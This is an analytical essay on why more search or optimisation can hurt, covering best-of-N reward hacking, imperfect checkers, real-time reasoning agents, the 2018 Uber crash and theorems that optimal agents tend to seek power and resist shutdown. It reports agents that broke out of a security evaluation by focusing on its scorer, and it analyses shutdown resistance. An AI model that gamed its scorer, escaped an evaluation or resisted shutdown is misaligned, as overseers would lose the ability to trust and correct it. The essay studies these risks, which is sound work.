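Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers. C measures how rarely the language model produces the answers the comparison policy would give. If that policy always answers correctly and the language model answers correctly one time in ten, C is 10.

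With C = 10 and ε² = 0.0001, the formula behaves as follows.

| N | Too few good answers (C/N) | Errors exploited (√(Nε²)) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are upper limits, and a particular system may do much better. But Huang and colleagues also prove that in some cases the loss does grow roughly as √(Nε²). They add that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual question.

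Their remedy, which they call inference-time pessimism, separates the amount of search from the strength of selection. It gives each answer the probability

ordinary probability × (score − λ)/β

or zero if the score is below λ. The designer sets β, and the program chooses λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible answers and β is 0.05.

| Answer | Ordinary probability | Score | Best of 1,000 | Pessimism |
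|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5 | Almost never | 32% |
| B | 9% | 0.8 | Almost never | 57% |
| C | 1% | 1.0 | Almost always | 10% |

Answer C may be brilliant, or its score may be wrong. Best-of-N picks it despite that risk, while the pessimistic method makes it only about ten times as likely as before, however many answers the program draws. A larger β would keep the program closer to its ordinary behaviour.

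Huang and colleagues tested both methods by drawing 8,192 answers to each question. The accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, changed by the following percentages on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
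| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the strongest, so a better scorer helped more than a more cautious search. The comparison is slightly biased towards pessimism, since Huang and colleagues report its result at the best value of β.

In their main experiment, accuracy under pessimism kept rising with N. They prove a weaker result, that for any β there is a floor below which expected quality will not fall, however large N becomes. They concede in a footnote that expected quality may still decline towards that floor if it starts above it.

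### Stopping at the peak

A designer could also keep best-of-N and look for the best value of N. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, in which case the designer has only one peak to find.

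The HedgeTune algorithm takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and finds the number of answers, N, at which drawing slightly more would not change the average true score. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random but favours higher-scoring ones, with a setting that controls how strongly it favours them.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested a proxy with a fault they had built in. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy match the true score except among its top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. Even when the fault affected only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-N had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

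In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell, they could find settings that reached the peak. In some runs, the small model's scores conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best policy was not to use them at all.

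This approach only avoids the decline, since ordinary best-of-N would still get worse if somebody increased N. It also needs true scores for the calibration sample. A company could pay experts to grade a few thousand answers and then rely on the proxy for millions more. However, the peak may move if users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that Huang's method treats all unusual answers alike and so rejects some that are genuinely better. They lower the scores of individual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from ordinary answers. The network predicts well on familiar kinds of answer and badly on strange ones, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. The adjusted score is

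reward model's score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, which Yu and colleagues call caution.

They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, then tested it on GSM8K, on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The reward model was OASST, the weakest of the four Huang and colleagues had used.

| Test | Score used | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
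|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Caution alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| | Caution alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Caution made the decline much smaller but did not end it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' table, although they describe it as improving steadily with N. On BigBench-Hard, the combined score fell 7.5 points.

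On both unfamiliar tests, the program did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking answer. One example suggests why. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the combined score moved it to 996th and, for another question, moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The short answer also followed the requested format and the long one didn't, so part of the benefit may come from selecting answers in the right format. An excellent but unusual answer would lose points in the same way as a bad one.

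### Looking further ahead in games

Over-optimisation involves a faulty goal, but more search can also do harm when the goal is right and only the evaluation function is wrong. Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games a program makes worse decisions the further it looks ahead, an effect he called pathology.

A simplified game shows how this can happen. Each position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose that the positions at the search limit are unrelated to one another and that the evaluation function misclassifies 10% of them. Suppose also that about 62% of them are won, which keeps the proportion the same at every level.

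Applying the evaluation function directly misjudges 10% of positions, while looking one move ahead misjudges 11.7%. In a lost position, both available moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. Misjudging either one makes the original position look won, which happens 19% of the time. In a won position, the program is wrong only about 7% of the time. The overall error rate rises to 14% when the program looks two moves ahead and 19% when it looks four moves ahead.

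Chess programs generally play better when they search more deeply, so real games must differ from this one. Neighbouring positions in chess resemble each other, so a strong position usually has several good continuations and one misjudgement is less likely to matter. Evaluation functions also tend to be more accurate near the end of a game. In 2010, Nau and colleagues reported in *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* that pathology was more common than people had thought. They found cases of it in two chess endgames, the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle.

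### Finding the most probable translation

Perfect search has given useless results in machine translation. A translation model gives a probability to every possible output sentence, so the obvious aim is to find the most probable one. Programs in the 2010s usually searched for it approximately, using beam search, which keeps a small number of promising partial sentences at each step.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne introduced an exhaustive search for the translation that a neural model scores as most probable. Beam search, keeping ten partial sentences at each step, missed that translation for more than half the sentences in an English–German test. But for about 52% of sentences, the most probable translation was empty.

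Long sentences are at a disadvantage because the model multiplies the probabilities of all their words. If a good translation has 20 words and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole sentence has a probability of

0.7^20 ≈ 0.0008

An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 beats a full translation with a lower probability. Beam search worked well because it rarely found the empty translation, so its search errors offset the model's scoring errors. Developers could improve the scoring by correcting for length, but improving only the search would have made the translations much worse.

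### Longer reasoning

A language model that reasons at length before answering is also searching, since it can try several approaches and discard some. Longer reasoning often helps, but researchers in 2025 found tasks on which it lowered accuracy.

Aryo Gema and colleagues constructed several tasks in which longer reasoning makes models less accurate in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one, the model is told that a person has an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and is asked how many fruits the person has. With longer reasoning, Anthropic's Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant percentage instead of answering two. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Longer reasoning led some models to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on plausible but weaker predictors such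 as sleep. Giving the models worked examples largely corrected this.

These tasks show that longer reasoning can do harm, but Gema and colleagues chose them to reveal failures, so the results don't indicate how common such failures are. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Comparing long answers with short ones can be misleading, because models write more when a question is hard. Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) by making models continue after they would have stopped. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. Using the same number of tokens for several separate attempts and taking the most common answer gave results up to 20% better. Designers therefore need to consider how to use extra computation as well as how much to use.

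### When answers can be checked

The case for more search is strongest when a program can check an answer exactly. A factorisation of a large number is easy to verify by multiplication, and a proof checker can confirm every step of a formal proof. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance of finding a right answer in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.01, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Extra attempts take time and money but can't make the program accept a wrong answer.

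In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues used a language model to repair faults in real software and ran automated tests on each attempt. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without an exact checker, the model usually produced a right answer among thousands of attempts, but choosing answers by majority vote or with a reward model stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

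Even a small error rate in the checker limits the gains. Suppose the checker passes every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones. The answer that the program finally accepts is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p = 0.01 and f = 0.01, an answer that passes has only about a 50% chance of being correct, and more attempts won't raise that chance. On a mixture of problems, more attempts may make the results worse. The program solves the easy problems early, so later attempts go mostly to problems it can't solve, where any answer that passes is wrong. Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied programming tasks with imperfect tests in *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024), and found that if wrong answers do enough harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

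A capable agent may also look for weaknesses in the checker. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents that broke out of a security evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Testing a particular system

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point at which further optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimisation. They reason that training never achieves its stated objective exactly and that the objective never fully expresses what the developers want. Without a precise description of these gaps, developers can't tell which ones stronger optimisation will turn into failures.

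HedgeTune does locate the turning point, which seems to contradict this, but it needs a sample of true scores and works only for the kinds of question in that sample. Developers can get such a sample for a system that answers mathematics questions. For a system that acts widely in the world, they may have no reliable measure of the true result, and a test that goes past the turning point could itself do lasting damage. Maier and colleagues' argument is more convincing for this second kind of system, although it doesn't establish how strict the limit should be.

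Where possible, the developers should test the system with increasing amounts of search and have independent judges grade the answers it selects. If true quality is still rising at the largest amount they intend to use, more search helps that system on those tasks. The judges have to grade the selected answers because a random sample of options can look almost perfect. In the example with one false score per 1,000 options, a check of 100 random options would find no fault 90% of the time. If the judges checked the winners of 100 searches through 1,000 options each, about 63 of those winners would be worthless.

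## Deciding before a deadline

A program with perfectly accurate scores can still fail if it finishes its search too late. How it should use its time depends on what it knows about the deadline. Russell and Subramanian work through the cases for a mail-sorting machine, their main illustration of bounded optimality.

A mail-sorting machine scans the address on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It has to finish before the next letter arrives, or the letters will jam. It can use several recognition procedures, each with a run time and a quality, which is the expected utility of following that procedure's recommendation. The numerical example has three procedures.

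| Procedure | Run time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 seconds | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 seconds | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 seconds | 0.7 |

The machine can run one procedure or several in turn. It then acts on the recommendation of the best one it has completed.

### Three kinds of time pressure

If the deadline is known in advance, the machine should run only the best procedure that can finish in time. With six seconds that is the medium procedure, and with seven it is the slow one. Running the fast procedure first would gain nothing and might leave too little time for the better one.

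Sometimes there is no deadline, but each second of delay reduces the value of the result by the same amount, as when a taxi waits with its meter running. The best program is then the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its run time. In Russell and Subramanian's simulations, a neural network that runs for t seconds reads an address correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). If each second subtracts 0.05, a two-second network is worth 0.73, a three-second network 0.78 and a four-second network 0.77, so the three-second network is the best of these.

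An uncertain deadline is more complicated. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine runs all three procedures in order. The fast one finishes after 2 seconds and the medium one after 7. The slow one would finish after 14, so it never contributes. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds half the time, and after 7 seconds 30% of the time, so the sequence is worth

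0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

The medium procedure alone is also worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the sequence has no advantage in this example. It would have one if the fast procedure took one second instead of two, because running it before the medium one would then be worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30.

The calculation assumes that a signal announces the deadline and that the machine can respond at once. Without a signal, the machine has to choose when to act. Running the original fast procedure first would then only delay the medium one's answer until the seventh second, and the sequence would be worth 0.15. Russell and Subramanian leave this common case aside. Their example of it is a researcher who keeps improving a paper while a rival may be about to publish.

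Their evidence for sequences comes from a simulation with 40 networks of different speeds. They compared the best sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which choose a network likely to finish in time for 50% or 90% of letters. The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute, where the sequence achieved about 7% more utility, a modest gain that needs no extra hardware. When they made the arrival times more variable, the sequence's results hardly changed, and it did better than the best single network.

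There is always an optimal sequence that runs its procedures in order from worst to best, so the designer only has to decide which ones to include. With 40 networks, there are about a trillion combinations, but dynamic programming finds the best one in roughly a million steps.

### Anytime algorithms

An anytime algorithm can be interrupted at any moment and tends to give better answers the longer it runs. A sequence of recognition procedures is a crude anytime algorithm, because its answer improves in a few large jumps. Chess programs use a smoother version called iterative deepening. They search one move ahead, then two, then three, and when time runs out they play the best move from the last completed search. With 35 legal moves in each position, all the shallower searches together add only about 3% to the number of positions scored in the deepest search.

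A performance profile is a graph of the quality of the answer against the time of interruption. For the mail sorter's sequence, quality is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 until the seventh and 0.5 after that. If every moment in ten seconds is equally likely to be the deadline, the value of the sequence is the area under this graph divided by ten:

(5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.25

Profiles can also settle a comparison without any probabilities. If one sequence's profile is at least as high as another's at every moment, that sequence is at least as good for any deadline.

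Some algorithms must be given their time limit before they start. A program can make such an algorithm interruptible by running it with a limit of 1 second, then 2, then 4, and so on. These runs finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the interruption comes after 14 seconds, the last completed run had a limit of 4 seconds, which is more than a quarter of the elapsed time. The fraction never falls below a quarter once the first run has finished, so a machine four times as fast would do at least as well as the original machine given the deadline in advance. Asymptotic bounded optimality, a weaker standard than bounded optimality, allows a fixed factor like this, and Russell and Subramanian use it to construct programs that suit any kind of time pressure.

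A language model's chain of thought is usually not an anytime algorithm. If the model stops halfway through its reasoning, it may not have produced an answer.

### Language models in moving games

In most tests of AI agents, the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of games that keep running while the agent thinks. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, it eats apples before they disappear, while avoiding obstacles and its own tail. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a scripted partner.

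Each game moves forward one step whenever the model has had time to generate a set number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default action. In Freeway and Snake the player keeps moving in the same direction, and in Overcooked it stands idle.

Wen and colleagues compared three designs. The reactive agent uses DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, to choose an action at every step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length and then produces a plan for several steps. AgileThinker runs both models in parallel. V3 receives the latest state of the game and whatever R1 has written so far, so it can use an unfinished plan.

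The table gives average scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best result that any agent achieved in each game.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Two threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent fails under time pressure because its plans are out of date by the time it finishes them. In one game of Snake, the snake moved while the agent was reasoning, and the old plan steered it into a wall. The reactive agent always acts on time but fails on hard tasks. At 8,000 tokens per step, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy level to 0.15 on the hard one, while the two-thread agent's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. In one case, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and trapped itself three steps later.

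Cutting R1's reasoning short did not combine the advantages of the two. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, R1 averaged 0.01, because the truncated reasoning usually contained no usable action. The second thread avoids this problem by extracting a move from the incomplete reasoning, so the pair behaves much more like an anytime algorithm.

Wen and colleagues also had R1 write a program to play the game, so that much of the thinking happened before the action, as it does with ACAS X's table. This worked well in Freeway when there was plenty of time, because a simple search finds a safe path through traffic. It worked badly in Snake and Overcooked, where R1's programs looked only a few steps ahead or didn't account for the partner's actions.

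The two-thread design seems to help most at intermediate time pressure, when the slow model has time to write something useful but not to finish. In Snake, the planning agent outscored it 0.96 to 0.83 at 32,000 tokens per step, and the reactive agent outscored it 0.48 to 0.42 at 4,000. Wen and colleagues repeated the test on hard levels with DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer model. At 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent averaged 0.42 and the two-thread agent 0.39.

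When the two threads had to share a limited throughput, their average score at 8,000 tokens per step fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, still far above either single agent. This suggests that most of the gain did not come from the extra computing power used to run two models at once.

These games are slow for something described as "real time". At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, about 0.047 seconds per token, even the harshest setting allows over three minutes per step. They checked their results using wall-clock time, with six minutes per step, and the two-thread agent again came first in all three games.

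### Training under time pressure

An agent with a fixed arrangement of fast and slow thinking can't decide for itself when to think longer about a position. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, to make that decision in two games, Frogger and Snake. For each game, they trained the model on three tasks and held out a fourth to test whether its skill carried over.

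They combined three techniques:

- The game keeps moving during training, so the model experiences the consequences of thinking for too long.
- The program inserts each new state of the game into the model's context while the model is still reasoning. The model can then change its mind before it acts.
- Training starts with 1,600 tokens per step and gradually reduces the allowance. To reach 50 tokens, the schedule cuts it by about a fifth every 40 training steps.

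They added the techniques one at a time in Snake. The table gives the share of the available reward that the model earned.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| New states added during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
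| Time pressure raised gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Letting the game move made the largest difference. Adding new states helped mainly when the model had time to reason across several of them, and the gradual schedule helped most on familiar tasks under high pressure. Because each row includes the techniques above it, the table doesn't show the schedule's effect on its own. On the new task at 50 tokens, the techniques after the first added little.

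The other agents failed in different ways. Schneider and colleagues distinguish logic errors, where the agent makes a fatal move, from real-time errors, where the agent dies in the game before it finishes reasoning. The results below are from the new Frogger task, with 50 tokens per step.

| Training | Logic errors | Real-time errors | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0% | 100% | 0% |
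| Fixed budget for each action | 75.8% | 0% | 24.2% |
| All three techniques | 11.7% | 19.0% | 69.3% |

The fixed-budget agent always answers in time, but its answers are often poor. It won 97.2% of games with 400 tokens per step, slightly more than the full method's 94.6%, so learning when to think matters mainly when time is short.

### Why the two studies disagree about two threads

In Schneider and colleagues' tests, AgileThinker earned an average of 18% of the reward on the new tasks, while their own method earned 83%. The two teams tested the design under very different conditions, so this may not contradict the earlier result.

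The two papers' time limits don't overlap. Wen and colleagues' tightest limit, 4,000 tokens per step, is ten times the loosest limit in the later paper. Their fast thread worked best with roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens of its own and scored poorly with 500. At 50 tokens per step, neither thread has enough tokens to do what the design requires.

The models also differ in size and training. DeepSeek's models have hundreds of billions of parameters and could play their roles from written instructions alone. Schneider and colleagues built both threads from a 4-billion-parameter model that they had trained in games that wait for the player to move. It had learned to play well but had not practised reading another thread's unfinished reasoning, whereas its main competitors had trained under the same time limits used in the tests. A fairer comparison would train both threads for their roles, but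 neither paper includes one.

The later paper is good evidence that training under time pressure helps a small model with very little time, but weak evidence against using two threads with large models and several minutes per step. Each team also found its own method best overall, in conditions it had chosen.

Small games let an experimenter change the time pressure alone, replay the same position and count each kind of error. But the games describe their state completely in text, offer a few discrete moves and run at a fixed pace. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their gradual schedule requires control over the speed of the environment, which nobody has in the physical world. Killing the frog in a game also does no lasting harm, so an agent can make thousands of fatal mistakes during training. The results show that agents trained in an environment that pauses while they decide can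 fail badly in one that keeps moving, but not how often a trained agent would fail on a road.

### What happens when time runs out

In Frogger, the game's designers chose to leave the frog where it is while the model computes its next move, even if the frog is in front of a car. Every real-time error in the game depends on this choice. Any machine that can run out of time has a default action like this, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

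The mail sorter's default is to send the letter to a reject bin, which takes no computing time. The value of that default affects which procedures the machine should run. The table gives the expected value of several programs in the ten-second example, where the machine falls back on the default if it has nothing better.

| Value of the default | Fast | Medium | Slow | Fast, then medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
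| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| −1 | −0.04 | −0.25 | −0.49 | 0.05 |

A machine with a good default can try the slow procedure, because being interrupted does little damage. If the default is harmful, the machine needs a quick answer, even a poor one, before it tries for a better one. Improving the default from 0 to 0.3 raises the best available result from 0.25 to 0.42 with the same procedures.

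Whether a default action is safe depends on the situation. Standing still is harmless for a robot in an empty corridor but not for a car on a railway crossing. Handing control to a person is safe only if the person is ready to take it.

### The Uber crash in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the software's records to reconstruct its decisions.

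The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded its record of her movement each time it changed the label. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

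The software recognised that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which it would not brake. This was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

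The software gave the operator no alert when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. Its design allowed hard braking only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.

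Concern about false alarms was reasonable, because sudden braking can cause a crash from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although needless braking may not have caused these collisions. The mistake was to use the same delay no matter how little time remained. Suppose an unnecessary emergency stop does 1 unit of harm and failing to brake for a person does 1,000. If the software has to decide immediately, it should brake whenever the probability of a real hazard is above about 0.1%. If the hazard is five seconds away, waiting a second for better information may still be worthwhile. If it is 1.2 seconds away, the same wait uses almost all the remaining time, and the car travels nearly 20 metres during the wait.

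Removing the delay might not have saved her, because the software limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started braking immediately within both limits would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The larger failure was that the software tracked her for four seconds without predicting where she was going.

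The car also had a simpler system that might have done better, Volvo's automatic emergency braking. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These figures are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Even so, a fast, limited system that could act while the main one was still computing would have been a far better default than an inattentive operator.

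According to Transport Topics, the NTSB's findings at the hearing covered the operator's inattention as well as the software. The contributing factors the NTSB listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and weak supervision by the state. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision.

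### Rules for falling back

Fully driverless cars have no operator to take over, so the software has to carry out the fallback itself. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News describes as the first global regulations for such systems (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The January draft of a companion regulation required a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

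Careful drivers slow down when they can't tell what is ahead, so a system held to the same standard should have some response between carrying on and emergency braking. The main text of the rules, UN Regulation No. 185, also includes fallback requirements, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists changes to them among the final amendments to that text.

The aim of a fallback is to reach a "mitigated risk condition", such as a controlled stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises a proposed amendment to the companion regulation that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term in part of an annex. The newer term is more accurate because stopping usually reduces risk but may not be the safest option.

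Regulators can learn which fallbacks work only if manufacturers report the ones that go wrong. In April 2026, two months before the forum adopted the rules, the engineering standards body SAE proposed a revision to the reporting requirements. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the text at the time did not require a report when a vehicle completed its fallback but stopped in an unsafe place, a term the regulation did not define. A stop on a railway crossing could therefore have counted as a successful fallback. The text also did not require a report if the vehicle came into conflict with other traffic on the way to a successful stop.

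## Whether weaker decision rules reduce power-seeking and resistance to shutdown

A controlled stop is a useful fallback only if the machine allows it. A delivery program gains no utility once it is switched off, so if it maximises expected utility, it has a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Stuart Russell summarises the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and access to other systems also help with nearly any task, so the same reasoning suggests that such a program will try to gain them.

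A modest goal can create the same incentive to resist shutdown as maximisation does. For example, a program that only has to make 100 deliveries by Friday will probably fail if somebody switches it off on Wednesday.

### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the argument into a theorem about Markov decision processes. Suppose a robot can go left and be off for good, or go right and end up in the kitchen, the hall or the garage and stay there. The four end states, including being off, have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The robot maximises its average reward over an endless future, so it goes wherever the 4 is. The 4 is on the right in 18 of the 24 possible assignments, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in three quarters of them.

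The proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes shutdown the best outcome, exchanging shutdown's reward with the kitchen's gives an assignment that makes staying on the best outcome. At least as many assignments must therefore put the best outcome in the larger set of end states as in the smaller one. This guarantees a fraction of only one half, but Turner and colleagues conjectured that the fraction would grow with the number of options. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved this in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n/(n + 1) of the assignments make the larger set at least as good as the smaller one.

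Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can choose among three end states has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power. But the action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for most reward functions. In one of their examples, it is optimal for only a third of them.

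The theorem has several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximises average reward, so rewards along the way don't matter. An agent with a short planning horizon may behave differently.
- The larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. Irregular chance events can prevent an exact match.
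- "Most" means a majority of the ways to rearrange the rewards, with every arrangement counting equally.

The theorem also allows exceptions. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose reward is zero at shutdown and negative everywhere else. The agent shuts itself down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

### Satisficers and quantilizers

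Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to any retargetable decision rule. In the simplest case, a rule is retargetable if, whenever it favours shutdown, the same swap of utilities makes it favour staying on. Maximising and always picking the worst outcome are both retargetable. The table gives the probability that the robot at the fork shuts down under four rules. The satisficer treats a utility of 3 or more as good enough.

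| Rule | Shutdown ranks 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Pick at random from those good enough | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Pick at random from all four | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Pick the worst | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% |

Averaged over all goals, every rule leads to shutdown 25% of the time, because there is one way to be off and three ways to stay on. A weaker rule changes which goals lead to shutdown, and how reliably, but not this average. The satisficer is more likely to stay on in half the cases and equally likely to stay on or shut down in the rest. It accepts shutdown only if being off is good enough, which is rarely true for a system with a task to complete.

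The proof covers only particular versions of these rules. Its satisficer picks uniformly at random from all the options that reach the threshold. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its choice depends on the order in which it searches. If it always considered shutdown first and a utility of 2 were good enough, it would shut down in three of the four columns.

For quantilizers, the proof assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely. Taylor's case for quantilizers depends on a base distribution that people have reason to trust, which will usually be far from uniform. Suppose that people in the robot's position accept shutdown 97% of the time and choose each of the other outcomes 1% of the time. Even if shutdown had the lowest utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would accept it with probability

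(0.5 − 0.03) / 0.5 = 94%

The same quantilizer would never accept shutdown if q were 0.03. A quantilizer can therefore greatly reduce resistance to shutdown, but only if resistance is rare in its base distribution and q is not too small. The proof also doesn't cover an agent that uses separate safety criteria to choose among the plans that meet its target.

The argument about trained systems is less rigorous. Changing the rewards can retarget a learning algorithm only towards outcomes it can find. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an early deep-learning method, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards couldn't make it leave. A method that explores better can learn to go wherever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that as training methods improve, they will become more retargetable and will produce agents that seek power under most reward functions.

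### What a tendency across goals predicts

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't assign rewards at random, but argue that it may still be hard to find a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli also point out that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the trained network will pursue reward.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a deeper objection, which it calls motivational inertness. How an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of how it will behave. Suppose a woman must choose between a glass of water and three glasses of different poisons. Most rearrangements of her preferences would lead her to drink poison, but nobody should expect her to.

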